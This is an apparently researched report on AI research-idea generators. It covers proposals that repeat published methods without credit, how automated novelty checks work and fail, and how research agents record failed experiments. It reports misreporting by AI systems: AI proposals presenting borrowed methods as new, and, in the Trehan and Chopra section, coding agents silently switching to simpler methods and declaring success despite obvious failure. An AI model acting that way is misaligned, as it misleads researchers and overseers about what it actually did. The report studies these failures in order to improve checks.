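The published examples did worse than the new proposals. Five of the 14 published examples (36%) had a confirmed score of 4 or 5, compared with seven of the 36 new proposals (19%). Of those five, three were by The AI Scientist and two were from the Stanford study.

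### One proposal and its source

One of the Stanford examples, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", is a proposal for estimating how unsure a language model is of its answer. The experts traced it to a method published more than a year earlier in *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023).

Lin and colleagues ask a model the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ in meaning. Suppose the question is which city had Zeus as its patron god, and the answers are "Olympia", "Zeus was the patron god of Olympia, Greece" and "Corinth". These three answers have two meanings between them. Counting meanings is harder when answers overlap only partly, as "Olympia" and "Greece" do, so Lin and colleagues treat the answers as points in a graph, with stronger links between more similar answers. One of their measures of uncertainty is

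U = Σ max(0, 1 − λₖ)

The λₖ are the eigenvalues of the graph's normalised Laplacian, a matrix that describes how the points are connected. If the answers fall into groups with complete agreement inside each group and none between groups, U equals the number of groups. U would be 2 for the Zeus answers. U can take values between whole numbers when there are partial overlaps.

The proposal follows the same sequence:

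| Step | AI proposal | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Generate five solutions with different prompts and temperature (randomness) settings | Generate several responses to the same input |
| 2 | Ask the model whether each pair of solutions is consistent and mutually supportive | Score the similarity of each pair, using shared words or a small classifier that detects entailment and contradiction |
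| 3 | Build a "resonance graph" with solutions as nodes and mutual support as links | Build a weighted graph with responses as nodes and similarity as links |
| 4 | Compute a "resonance score" from graph centrality, for example with PageRank | Compute uncertainty from the graph, for example from its eigenvalues or the responses' average distance from the centre |
| 5 | Convert the score to a calibrated uncertainty, using validation data | Optionally calibrate the measure to match the probability that an answer is correct |

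The two methods differ in steps 2 and 4. In step 2, the proposal asks the model itself to compare the solutions. In step 4, it uses PageRank, which scores how well connected each solution is, while U measures the spread of the whole set. These are real changes, and a paper could reasonably test whether either one helps. But the proposal presents the graph itself as the new idea, and the source paper's authors confirmed the score of 5.

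Missing the source would also have spoiled the experiment, because the proposal's baselines don't include Lin and colleagues' method. The three baselines are the model's own output probabilities, Monte Carlo dropout, and disagreement between answers to different prompts. Anyone who followed the plan could have beaten all three and reported a success without learning whether the proposal's changes improved on the method they had unknowingly repeated.

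### Two questions that lead to different searches

Three Stanford reviewers had already given this proposal a 6 for novelty, meaning "reasonably novel". All three noticed that it resembled other methods that check whether a model's answers agree. But one had looked for earlier work with exactly the same idea and found none, and said that using a graph to estimate uncertainty was new.

No search can fully establish that an idea is new, so a reader who is asked that question stops when a reasonable effort turns up nothing. The reader is also likely to start with the proposal's own vocabulary, and "resonance graph" is a poor query for a paper that calls the same thing a "weighted adjacency matrix". A reader who is asked where the idea came from starts by assuming that it has a source, so it is natural to describe what each step does in ordinary technical terms and keep looking after the first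 search fails. If this reader finds a paper, other people can compare the two methods for themselves.

Pruthi's lecture slides, *Detecting AI Slop in Research and Beyond*, present this change of instruction as the main difference from earlier evaluations. But Si and colleagues' reviewers spent an average of 32 minutes on each review and also had to judge feasibility, excitement and likely effectiveness, so some of what Gupta and Pruthi's experts found may be due to their extra time. Separating the two effects would require giving the same documents to two randomly chosen groups of experts, with the same time limit and different questions.

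A reader who expects to find a source may accept a loose match. Gupta and Pruthi compare the task to looking for bugs in software, where people find more bugs if they assume there are some, and can then confirm each one objectively. The comparison is only partly right, because a programmer can usually demonstrate a bug by running the code, whereas it is a matter of opinion whether two methods are similar enough to count as the same.

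### Automated plagiarism detectors

An hour of an expert's time per document is expensive, so Gupta and Pruthi also tested whether software could find the sources. They took 40 published papers on each of the 12 topics and had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, rewrite all 480 as research proposals that disguised their origin. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had refused to do this.

They then tested Claude and GPT-4o as detectors in three ways. In the first, the model received both the disguised proposal and its source, and only had to recognise the match. In the second, it had to rely on what it had learned in training. In the third, it searched Semantic Scholar for possible sources and compared them with the proposal, much as the novelty checks inside idea generators do. On a subset of 36 proposals, Gupta and Pruthi also tried OpenScholar, an academic search system with 45 million papers, and Turnitin,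 a commercial plagiarism detector used by many universities.

| Detector | Information available | Proposals | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Proposal and source paper | 480 | 89.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Proposal and source paper | 480 | 88.8% |
| GPT-4o | Proposal and literature search | 480 | 68.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Proposal and literature search | 480 | 51.3% |
| GPT-4o | Proposal only | 480 | 32.7% |
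| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Proposal only | 480 | 1.3% |
| OpenScholar | Proposal and its own database | 36 | 0% |
| Turnitin | Proposal and its own database | 36 | 0% |

The models were good at recognising a source when given it, but much worse at finding it themselves. GPT-4o's lead over Claude in the memory test may not mean much, since GPT-4o had written the disguised versions.

This test was probably easier than real use, because GPT-4o had deliberately copied each proposal from a single source, while an idea generator may mix several papers and add something of its own. On the real documents with confirmed scores of 4 or 5, OpenScholar listed the source among its suggested related papers only once, and Turnitin never found it. The test also contained only plagiarised proposals, so it didn't measure how often a detector wrongly flags original ones.

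Gupta and Pruthi also tried simply asking language models to include citations in their proposals. The models mostly cited a few famous papers.

### How much weight the 24% can bear

The 24% figure (12 of 50 documents) comes from a small sample. If the sample were random, the 95% confidence interval would be roughly 14% to 37%, but the experts chose which proposals to assess, and more than a quarter of the documents were published examples. Gupta and Pruthi regard 24% as a lower bound because one expert working alone will miss some sources. Missed sources do lower the figure, but the instruction to presume plagiarism raises it, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

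A more serious problem is that the experts assessed no human proposals, since people also borrow methods without credit. When a peer reviewer raised this, Gupta and Pruthi used a language model to extract concerns about plagiarism from existing peer reviews of 990 papers from four conferences held in 2016 and 2017. The rates of serious concerns ranged from 0.8% to 6.3%. But those conference reviewers had not been told to look for sources. If the instruction matters as much as Gupta and Pruthi argue, their comparison understates the human rate by an unknown amount.

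The result also depends on how raters judge whether a method was borrowed. Gupta and Pruthi told their reviewers that they knew of no standard scale for plagiarism in research, so they had made their own. Source authors lowered the experts' scores in ten of the 18 cases they checked, six times by one point and four times by two or more. One peer reviewer concluded from this that each document needed two or three independent ratings. But the corrections also make the confirmed figure more credible, since authors who wanted credit for their work would have had a reason to leave high scores alone. If only step-by-step matches count as copying, the confirmed figure is seven documents (14%), those with a score of 5.

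Even source authors can find it hard to tell whether an AI-written manuscript has plagiarized their work. Briefly's *What counts as plagiarism?*, a digest of a *Nature* feature, describes one such case involving Byeongjun Park, a researcher at the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology. Park's paper was about improving the training of diffusion models, which generate images, while a manuscript by The AI Scientist proposed a new architecture for them. Park did not think the manuscript had copied his paper directly, but was surprised by how similar the core method was. The AI Scientist's developers rejected the charge of plagiarism, telling *Nature* that the experts had merely found related work that the system had not cited. Northwestern University's *Policing plagiarism of ideas in generative AI-assisted research writing* (2026) reports on a commentary that treats the definition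 of plagiarism as unsettled and holds researchers who use the tools responsible for attribution.

The study cannot distinguish copying from independent discovery, though the Stanford generator's instructions prohibited the model from copying the papers it retrieved. For the question of repeated work, the overlap matters more than what it is called, because in either case a researcher who trusted the proposal would have spent weeks on an already published method.

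All 50 documents came from systems built in 2024, so the percentage should not be applied to the systems of 2026. Newer models search better and may recognise more sources, but they may also be better at giving an old method a new description. Sakana AI submitted papers by a later version of The AI Scientist to a workshop at ICLR 2025, and one received an average score of 6.33, above the average acceptance threshold for human authors. That score does not settle the question, because the reviewers were assessing the paper in the usual way, as the Stanford reviewers had been. Complaints about scholarly standards have also continued. In August, Scientific American (2026) reported that some mathematicians were losing patience with AI-produced mathematics, and quoted one who wanted OpenAI held to the same academic standards as everyone else. That complaint is about conduct and does not show how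 often AI systems repeat earlier work.

### Why the study does not count repeated failures

The experts could trace a proposal only to published work, and most published methods worked. Lin and colleagues found that their simple measures predicted the quality of a model's answers well. The AI proposal therefore repeated a successful method, and carrying it out would probably have produced decent results.

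A proposal that repeated an unpublished failure would have looked as original to these experts as to the Stanford reviewers. Some of the 16 documents that scored 1 or 2 may therefore describe dead ends, but the study doesn't show how many.

Gupta and Pruthi asked each source paper's authors how similar the proposed method was to their own. A follow-up could also ask whether they had tried the parts that were different. They are the people most likely to know, because they have often tried several versions of their method and published the one that worked. Lin and colleagues, for instance, might be able to say whether they had ever tried PageRank or asked the model to compare its own answers, and what happened.

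## How automated novelty checks work and what they miss

When a system produces thousands of ideas, nobody can check each one with the researchers who published earlier work, so most idea generators rely on an automated novelty check. How well it catches repeats of published work depends heavily on the model, the wording of its instructions and the papers it can search. These checks generally don't assess whether the earlier attempt succeeded.

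### The AI Scientist's search loop

*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early novelty check. A language model receives an idea, a description of the task and the starting code, with instructions to be a harsh critic of novelty. It writes a query for Semantic Scholar, and the system returns the top ten results with their abstracts. The model can then try another query or give a verdict. It should call the idea not novel if it has found a paper that overlaps significantly, and novel if it has searched enough without finding one. The model can therefore call an old idea novel because its queries missed the earlier work.

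In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) ran AI Scientist on reducing the energy use of recommender systems, which suggest films or products to users. It generated ten ideas, and the researchers supplied two more as examples. The novelty check labelled all twelve as novel. One was micro-batching for stochastic gradient descent, a standard training method that adjusts a model repeatedly using small samples of data. Micro-batching, which divides those samples into smaller pieces, was already well known.

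One of the researchers' own examples, "e-fold cross-validation", was also in the literature. The earlier papers used the same term and Semantic Scholar listed them, so vocabulary was no obstacle to finding them. Beel and colleagues blame the check's reliance on keyword matching. They tested only one topic, and the check had occasionally rejected an idea in earlier trials.

### How ClaimNov compares claims

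The AI Scientist's check gives one verdict on a whole proposal, although most proposals mix old and new parts. *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClaimNov, a check that first examines each claimed contribution separately.

ClaimNov uses a small language model, GPT-4o-mini, to extract one to four claims from the proposal and label each as a problem, a method, a resource such as a dataset, or a result. It has already done the same with the abstract of every paper in its reference pool, the earlier work it can search. It then converts each new claim into an embedding and retrieves the most similar earlier claims with the same label, taking at most one from each paper. It looks for at least ten matches, and up to 40 in a large pool.

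GPT-4o-mini next scores how far each earlier claim covers the new one:

| Level | Meaning | Converted score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unrelated | 0 |
| 2 | Same topic only | 0.25 |
| 3 | Partly covered, with important differences | 0.5 |
| 4 | Mostly covered, with minor details missing | 0.75 |
| 5 | Fully covered | 1 |

ClaimNov sorts the converted scores from highest to lowest and combines them into a single coverage score for the claim:

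a = Σ αⁱ⁻¹eᵢ / Σ αⁱ⁻¹

Here eᵢ is the score of the i-th best match, and α is 0.5, so each match counts half as much as the one before it. The claim's novelty is 1 − a. Suppose a claim has just three matches, at levels 5, 3 and 2. Their converted scores are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and their weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The weighted scores add up to 1 + 0.25 + 0.0625 = 1.3125, and the weights add up to 1.75. Coverage is 1.3125 / 1.75 = 0.75, so the claim's novelty is 0.25.

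The claim in this example gets some credit for novelty even though one paper fully covers it. It would get more credit if the other matches were weaker. If one paper fully covers a claim and nine others are unrelated, coverage is only about 0.5. The score therefore measures both how crowded an area is and whether anyone has made the same claim.

ClaimNov scores a whole proposal by taking a weighted average of the novelty of its claims. A problem claim has a weight of 0.4, a result 0.3, a method 0.2 and a resource 0.1. If the claim above is a method claim and the proposal's only other claim is a problem claim with a novelty of 0.75, the proposal scores (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) / 0.6, or about 0.58. Liu and colleagues chose the weights to reflect their view of AI research, and other fields might need different ones.

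A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, makes the final decision; this number does not determine it. The model reads the claims, their closest matches, the coverage levels and the abstracts of the matched papers. If it judges that any one paper addresses the same core problem with the same core approach, it rejects the proposal and names that paper.

Two of the published examples show the difference between repeating an old idea and reusing part of one. The first proposal was a disguised copy of a paper on reinforcement learning, which covered three of the proposal's four claims at level 4. The judge scored it 0.52 and rejected it, but passed it when the source paper was no longer in the pool. The second proposal, on designing molecules that chemists can make, scored 0.71 and passed. A conference reviewer had traced part of its method to an earlier paper, but the judge found no single paper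 that combined all its contributions.

### An audit of existing checks

Liu and colleagues also compared ClaimNov with seven existing checks. They built four datasets with a total of 1,060 proposals:

- **Disguised papers (400).** Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrote 100 recent machine learning papers as proposals, with four levels of disguise. A check should reject a proposal when its source is in the pool and pass it when the source is missing. The main results use 380 of these, because some pools would have held nothing but the source.
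- **Later-realised ideas (400).** Sonnet generated ideas from papers published in 2025. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, selected ideas with at least one contribution that appeared in later research and none that appeared in the pool. A check should pass them.
- **Disputed claims (160).** These proposals came from conference submissions in which a reviewer had attributed one contribution to an earlier paper. A check should identify that paper without rejecting the whole proposal for it.
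- **Hybrids (100).** Sonnet added one contribution from an earlier paper to each of 100 later-realised ideas. A check should pass the proposal and name the paper.

Four of the seven checks already gave a verdict or a clear warning: The AI Scientist's search loop, the filter from the Stanford idea generator, the check in an idea generator called CoI-Agent, and a keyword comparison from a research agent called AutoResearchClaw. The other three, from ResearchAgent, ScholarEval and the second version of The AI Scientist, produced ratings or comments, so Liu and colleagues added a rule to turn these into a verdict. They also built a baseline modelled on OpenNovelty, a system that judges a paper's contributions one by one.

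| Check | Disguised papers rejected, source in pool | Disguised papers rejected, source removed | Later-realised ideas rejected | Hybrids passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | 100% | 23.9% | 51.8% | 18% |
| Stanford filter | 100% | 94.5% | 96.0% | 0% |
| CoI-Agent | 96.8% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 76% |
| AutoResearchClaw | 22.4% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| ResearchAgent | 88.9% | 68.4% | 98.5% | 2% |
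| ScholarEval | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| The AI Scientist, version 2 | 95.3% | 30.8% | 39.2% | 29% |
| OpenNovelty-style baseline | 99.7% | 10.0% | 11.5% | 83% |
| ClaimNov | 96.6% | 4.7% | 1.5% | 91% |

Most checks that rejected nearly all the old work also rejected many ideas that researchers later carried out. The Stanford filter caught every disguised paper but rejected almost everything else too. CoI-Agent is the main exception among the existing checks. On disguised papers and ideas later carried out, its overall performance did not differ significantly from ClaimNov's once Liu and colleagues accounted for many proposals sharing the same source.

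The decision rule probably explains much of the difference. The Stanford filter compares an idea with five papers one at a time and rejects it if any one matches, so it has five chances to reject an idea wrongly. When Liu and colleagues changed ClaimNov to judge each candidate paper separately, the share of later-realised ideas it rejected rose from 1.5% to 56.8%. ScholarEval's zeros also reflect the decision rule that Liu and colleagues had added. With the best threshold for this data, ScholarEval caught 94.5% of the disguised papers and rejected 29.5% of the later-realised ideas.

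The same checks were far more lenient in earlier studies. In the 2024 Stanford study, the filter removed about 1% of proposals, and The AI Scientist's check accepted all twelve ideas in Beel and colleagues' test. The audit used a newer model and gave it small pools of closely related papers instead of an open database. The audit did not separate the effects of these changes, but the contrast shows that a check's design alone does not determine how strict it is.

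### What the planted papers made easier

In the test with disguised papers, Liu and colleagues placed the source in a pool with at most 19 other papers, which made the search very easy. BM25, a standard method of ranking documents by shared words, put the source first for all 347 of the disguises they tried it on. The high catch rates therefore mostly measure whether a model recognises a source it already has. Gupta and Pruthi had found that models are much better at this than at finding the source themselves.

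ClaimNov was less reliable with larger pools. It caught 28 of the 40 most heavily disguised proposals when each pool held about 200 papers, down from 35 in the smaller pools. CoI-Agent caught 35 in the larger pools, but it wrongly rejected eight proposals after the source was removed from the pool, while ClaimNov wrongly rejected one.

Deliberate copies are also easier to catch than ideas that happen to resemble earlier work. Sonnet generated 3,000 ideas for the audit, and Opus matched 837 of them to an existing paper that appeared to contain the same idea. Liu and colleagues ran ClaimNov on 407 of these, and it rejected only 18%. A simpler judge that read the eight nearest abstracts, without analyzing claims, rejected 55%.

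Opus's matches contained errors, so human annotators checked 15 of them and agreed that nine ideas had already been done. A version of ClaimNov that always retrieved ten matches rejected one of the nine. The simpler judge rejected seven, but it also rejected three of the six ideas that the annotators considered new. ClaimNov therefore seems to avoid false alarms partly by missing repeats that are not close copies. This small test may be more relevant than the 97% catch rate to someone who wants to avoid repeating earlier work.

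The later-realised ideas are also an imperfect test of false alarms. Annotators examined 45 of them and confirmed only 28 as new, and Liu and colleagues estimate that about 60% of the full set would be confirmed. Some rejections that looked like false alarms were therefore correct. Even so, the Stanford filter rejected 24 of the 28 confirmed ideas, and The AI Scientist's check rejected 11 of them.

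Publication bias also affects this dataset, because it includes an idea only if a later paper contained one of the idea's contributions. A failed, unpublished attempt could not qualify an idea for inclusion. The audit can therefore show that a check would have blocked work that researchers later published, but not how often a check lets through ideas that researchers tried and abandoned.

ClaimNov also did not reliably identify which part of a proposal was old. In the hybrids, it ranked the paper that had supplied the added contribution first in 25 of 100 cases, while BM25 did so in 74. This weakness matters to anyone who wants to learn from failures, because a proposal that combines several methods may depend on one that has already failed.

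### Agreement with expert reviewers

The audit tested whether checks could recognise existing work. Other researchers have compared models' novelty judgements with those of expert reviewers. In *Is this Idea Novel?*, Schopf and Färber (2026) built a benchmark called RINoBench from 1,381 papers submitted to ICLR in 2022 and 2023. They kept only papers whose reviewers had given similar novelty scores, and converted each paper's average score to a scale from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly innovative). A language model rewrote each paper as a short research idea.

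Seven models then scored the 277 ideas in the test set. With each idea, the models received the titles and abstracts of related papers that the original authors had cited, so they did not have to search. Schopf and Färber used macro-F1 to measure agreement. This is the average of the F1 values for the five possible scores, and perfect agreement gives 100. The F1 value for a score combines how often the model is right when it gives that score with the share of ideas that should get that score and do.

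The best model, GPT-5, reached 17.2, below the 18.5 or so that choosing scores at random would give. The models rarely gave extreme scores, and none correctly identified any of the 15 ideas that the reviewers had scored as 1. The models also did poorly when near misses counted for something. GPT-5's scores were wrong by 0.93 points on average, whereas answering 3 every time would have been wrong by 0.86.

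The models' explanations were much better than their scores. By an automated measure, GPT-5's explanations covered about 90% of the points reviewers had made about what was already known, and the papers provided supported almost all of its claims about earlier work. It often described the overlap but did not weigh it as the reviewers had. Someone using such a check may therefore learn more from the papers and similarities it lists than from its verdict.

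RINoBench covers older models and requires fine distinctions on a five-point scale. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models an easier task, and they did better. The test set contained 154 ICLR 2026 submissions that reviewers had praised as original and 145 that reviewers had criticised as unoriginal, all from the top or bottom of their research areas. The models judged whether each idea was novel. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 80.5 on macro-F1, averaged here over only two categories, and the other five models scored between 60.7 and 75.2.

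A novelty check can agree with reviewers without recognising earlier attempts at an idea. A reviewer may call an idea unoriginal because it is an obvious combination of known methods, even if nobody has tried that combination. A check that learned to imitate reviewers could reject it for the same reason, and a user could mistake the rejection for evidence that someone had already tested the idea.

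### Verdicts that change with the wording

Sternlicht and colleagues also tested how much a judge's verdicts depend on its setup. They paired each of the 154 original submissions with an idea that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written on the same broad topic, and asked six models which idea in each pair was more novel. They assumed that the published idea was always more novel. An expert who examined 30 pairs without knowing the sources chose the published idea every time, even though a strong judge had got 25 of those pairs wrong.

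One version of the prompt told the judge that reviewers at a leading conference had found one idea novel and the other not. Another version left out the reviewers and asked only which idea was novel. Switching to the second version changed GPT-5.4's verdict on 55.8% of the pairs and lowered its accuracy by 52.6 percentage points, to below 50%, with ties counted as wrong. Even if the assumed answers are wrong, the changed verdicts show that the judge is unstable, because two different verdicts on the same pair cannot both be correct.

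The same change in prompt wording could help one model and harm another, so it is risky to validate a prompt with one model and then use it with the next. This sensitivity to wording also casts doubt on claims that a new idea generator produces more novel ideas than an older one. When Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from stronger and weaker models, changing only the judge's prompt reversed or altered between a quarter and a third of the verdicts on average.

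Giving the judges five related abstracts from a literature search improved accuracy for only some models, and by at most 16 points. In one case, a judge correctly accepted an idea that combined two concepts, but dismissed it as a direct combination of existing ingredients after being given separate papers on each concept. In another, a judge rightly called an idea a broad mixture of known components, but accepted it after being given related papers. Such errors matter particularly for AI-generated ideas, since Chen and colleagues found that models tend to combine existing work.

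More elaborate systems did not solve the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, scored 78 on macro-F1 with unlimited searches. That was 11 points below Claude Opus 4.6 with five abstracts, at ten times the cost. The AI Scientist's search loop and another specialised system, Idea Novelty Checker, scored 8 to 29 points below the cheapest plain prompt and cost up to 32 times as much.

### Why a novelty verdict is not a record of what failed

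Even a perfectly accurate novelty check would not give researchers the information they need to avoid dead ends. The next table compares the correct novelty verdict with that information.

| Earlier attempt | Correct novelty verdict | Useful advice |
|---|---|---|
| Published, and the approach worked | Not new | Cite it, then build on it or compare against it |
| Published, and the approach failed under the same conditions | Not new | Do not repeat it without a new reason |
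| Published, and the approach failed under conditions that no longer apply | Not new | Consider trying again |
| Failed and never published | New to the literature | Find out what happened before repeating it |
| Nobody has tried it | New | Test it if it looks promising |

Novelty checks miss repeats of unpublished failures because there is no record to find. When a failure was published, a check may reject an idea that deserves another attempt. For example, a strict check could have rejected the Stanford project that returned to telling a model to forget dangerous knowledge, even though that project improved on the earlier method.

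ClaimNov's instructions largely leave out whether an earlier approach worked. The final judge decides whether an earlier paper addressed the same problem in the same way, but is not asked to consider what the paper found. Outcomes can enter at an earlier stage as result claims, but the coverage scale runs from "unrelated" to "fully covered" and has no level for a finding that contradicts the new claim. According to the instructions, a different direction of effect may be what makes a claim new.

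This could make a repeated failure look more novel. Suppose a proposal contains a method claim and a result claim that the method will work. If earlier papers fully cover both, the proposal's novelty is 0. If earlier papers instead used the same method and found that it did not work, GPT-4o-mini could reasonably score the result claim at level 1, since no earlier paper reported the predicted success. With ClaimNov's weights, novelty would rise to 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6. The final judge might still reject the proposal after reading the abstracts. None of the four datasets tests this situation specifically.

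Adding a question about outcomes to the final prompt would be easy. ClaimNov already names the closest paper when it rejects an idea, so the judge could also report whether that paper's approach worked and under what conditions. But the judge would need to read more than abstracts, and it could still report only on published attempts.

### Systems that use earlier outcomes

At least one idea generator takes a form of failure into account in its verdict. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes IdeaSpark, which draws on 1,947 papers submitted to three machine learning conferences between 2021 and 2025, including 722 that were rejected. The researchers sorted the papers into 15 general research strategies, such as questioning a common assumption, and used a language model to summarise how accepted papers succeeded with each strategy and how rejected ones went wrong.

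IdeaSpark audits each new idea against lessons from rejected papers. A typical lesson is that a combination of methods may be indistinguishable from the sum of its parts. The system must abandon an idea that clearly repeats a problem from those papers or uses exactly the same mechanism as a recent paper. In borderline cases, it can request a limited revision.

Reviewers also reject papers for weak experiments, poor explanations or lack of novelty, so a rejected method may work well. The rejected papers used the same general strategies as the accepted ones, which Zhao and colleagues take as evidence that execution matters more than the choice of strategy. They left paper identifiers out of the lessons so that the model could not use them to invent citations. As a result, a user cannot look up who tried an approach, what happened, or whether the same conditions still apply.

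Zhao and colleagues used automated judges to compare the quality and novelty of ideas from IdeaSpark and other systems. IdeaSpark received the highest quality scores, but the study did not measure whether IdeaSpark's audit prevented anyone from repeating a failed experiment. The novelty judge compared each idea's problem, mechanism, insight and application with earlier work, and lowered the score for every match. GPT-5.5 without a literature search produced ideas that scored as highly novel but much lower on quality. Zhao and colleagues call these ideas "novel-but-empty" because they were too vague to match anything specific. Selecting for novelty alone can therefore reward ideas that omit the details needed to recognise an earlier attempt.

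Some systems also keep the outcomes of their own work. The AI Scientist can give its idea generator the review scores of ideas it has already completed, although the prompt for its novelty check does not mention them. Liu and colleagues' survey of research systems includes DeepScientist, which uses an archive of its own findings to assess the value of new hypotheses. Because such a system runs the experiments itself, it can keep the unsuccessful results even if nobody publishes them.

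## How research agents handle their own failed experiments

A research agent that saves its failed experiments still has to judge correctly why they failed. If it blames the idea for a failure caused by a bug, its record may wrongly steer later agents away from that idea. Three sets of runs published in 2026 show how such mistakes happen and how some agents avoid them.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to have AI agents turn a machine learning idea into a finished paper. Six agents running on Gemini 2.5 Pro planned and evaluated the work, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran most of the experiments. The system generated ideas by combining pairs of papers from a pool of more than 135. Trehan and Chopra narrowed these ideas to four, using automated reviews and comments from the source papers' authors. Three attempts failed, and the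 fourth became a published negative result.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to review what the agents wrote. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had $3,000 for its own model use, separate credit for computing, and 120 hours, which the team later extended by 24.

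Prime Intellect, a company that trains AI models, tested agents on the nanoGPT speedrun, which is scored automatically. Agents try to train a small language model to a loss (prediction error) of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. They may change only the optimiser, which is the procedure that adjusts the model's weights, and related settings. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) covers about 10,000 experiments that two agents ran in the spring. The company's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) covers 153 runs by 18 models without internet access, the longest of which lasted more than eight days.

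*The Life of a Negative Result*, a commentary on the two later studies, points out that a wrong hypothesis, a bug, random noise and unsuitable settings can all produce the same poor result. Before an agent records an idea as failed, it needs to rule out bugs, noise and unsuitable settings, and then decide how broadly its conclusion applies.

### Code that did not test the idea

None of Trehan and Chopra's three failed attempts produced a fair test of the idea.

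| Idea | What happened | Evidence about the idea |
|---|---|---|
| Game-playing agents that learn to communicate with unfamiliar partners | The coding agent kept returning to an abandoned software library and wrote only a skeleton of the method | None |
| A planner that searches possible futures in a world with chance events | The coding agent replaced the search with a simpler method when training ran too slowly | None |
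| A world model (a model that predicts what happens next) that learns to reproduce another AI model's perception of a scene instead of its pixels | The code supplied rewards of zero and blocked the training signal from the new objective | None |
| Detecting attempts to bypass a model's safety training by checking whether its answers are inconsistent | The experiment ran, and the detector missed most attempts | Negative for one version of the method |

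The planner could handle only one situation at a time, but the training code fed it batches, and after an hour training had completed less than 1% of the required steps. Claude Code then switched to a standard method without tree search. Trehan and Chopra call this implementation drift. The evaluating agent found that the project's name no longer described its algorithm and that the test was too easy. The new method and the baseline both avoided nearly every disaster in a simple grid game, so even a correct implementation could hardly have shown an advantage.

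The world-model project is the clearest case so far of an AI system proposing something that an expert had already tried without success. Trehan and Chopra sent the idea to researchers who wrote its two source papers. One called it worth exploring, but the other said it was "one of the first things" they had tried, and that this kind of objective can miss the fine detail needed for control. The system had no information about that attempt when it proposed the idea, but Trehan and Chopra knew about it when they went ahead with the experiment.

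The agents' experiment could not confirm the expert's experience because the baseline scored 95% below established results and the new objective never influenced the part of the model it was supposed to train. If the agents had recorded the approach as failed, their record would have matched the expert's experience only by coincidence. A later reader might then have counted two independent failures when there was only the expert's, and nobody had written down its exact conditions.

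Trehan and Chopra list six recurring failure patterns:

- falling back on software and habits from the training data
- drifting towards simpler implementations
- losing track of earlier decisions
- declaring success despite obvious failure
- lacking practical knowledge of the field
- designing experiments poorly

The first two can produce false dead ends, while declaring success hides real failures. The researchers traced some of the false successes to agents that evaluated an experiment from its summary report instead of the raw logs. An agent that wrote failure records from the same summaries would pass on the same errors.

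These observations come from four projects with models from 2025, and Trehan and Chopra did not measure how often each pattern occurred. People ended most of the failed experiments, so the study provides little evidence of when the agents would have given up.

Newer models still discard good ideas because of bugs. In Prime Intellect's August runs, Grok 4.5 twice rejected row normalisation, which evens out the size of the updates to different rows of a weight matrix. Both times, the cause was a scaling error in its own code. The idea was sound, since Claude Code had obtained a modest gain from a form of it in the spring.

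Kimi K3 was more careful with an optimiser called SOAP. In the first test, SOAP ended with a loss of 4.788, compared with about 3.31 for the baseline. K3 reproduced the poor performance on a small artificial problem and found that SOAP's updates were almost at right angles to the correct direction. The code had carried a running average into a new coordinate system where it was no longer valid. Fixing this lowered the loss to 3.571, which was still clearly worse than the baseline. K3 then rejected SOAP, based on a result that reflected the method more than the bug.

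A useful check on the code confirms that the baseline reaches its known performance, that the program implements the proposed method, and that the method works on a simple problem with a predictable answer.

### Similar ideas and different judgements

Prime Intellect found that almost every model came up with the same winning ideas, all similar to methods in the literature. The company did not publish a measure of this overlap. In one set of runs in the spring, it had required ideas to pass a novelty check, and none that passed beat the baseline.

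The models' results still differed greatly. Claude Fable 5 cut the baseline of 3,290 steps to 2,726, Claude Opus 5 to 2,920 and Grok 4.5 to 3,120, while the best human result was 2,600. Grok 4.5 did worse than Opus 5 even though its best run included more experiments, 399 compared with 292, according to Prime Intellect's results table, *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*. Prime Intellect attributes the differences mainly to how the models ran and interpreted their experiments.

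This overlap makes shared failure records more valuable, but it also makes an incorrect entry more damaging, because one agent's bug could lead all the others to avoid a good idea.

Noise is one source of incorrect entries. The speedrun's rules guard against false successes but have no similar rule to prevent good ideas from being rejected. To claim a record, an agent must train its recipe with eight fixed random seeds, the numbers that determine random choices such as the model's starting weights. The average loss must be below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, which reduces the chance of passing by luck to about one in a thousand.

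The size of the margin gives a rough idea of the problem. If losses follow a normal distribution, a one-in-a-thousand chance corresponds to 3.09 standard errors, so the standard deviation of a single run is about

σ ≈ (3.28 − 3.27859) × √8 / 3.09 ≈ 0.0013

When the loss has a standard deviation of 0.0013 across seeds, the difference between two single runs with different seeds has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0013, or about 0.0018. A change that lowers the loss by 0.001 on average would look harmful in nearly three out of ten such comparisons.

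Weaker models rejected whole families of ideas after testing one seed. Stronger models used three seeds for borderline results and ran eight only when their own estimate of the noise justified it. The noise estimate in Prime Intellect's instructions was slightly too high, and in 62 of about 100 runs the agent measured the noise itself instead of relying on that figure. Those runs tended to rank near the top.

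In 42 runs, the agent also found that repeating a recipe with the same seed changes the loss slightly, because the processors' calculations are not perfectly repeatable. This variation is much smaller than the variation between seeds, so comparing two recipes on the same seed can reveal differences that an ordinary comparison would miss, and it takes no extra compute.

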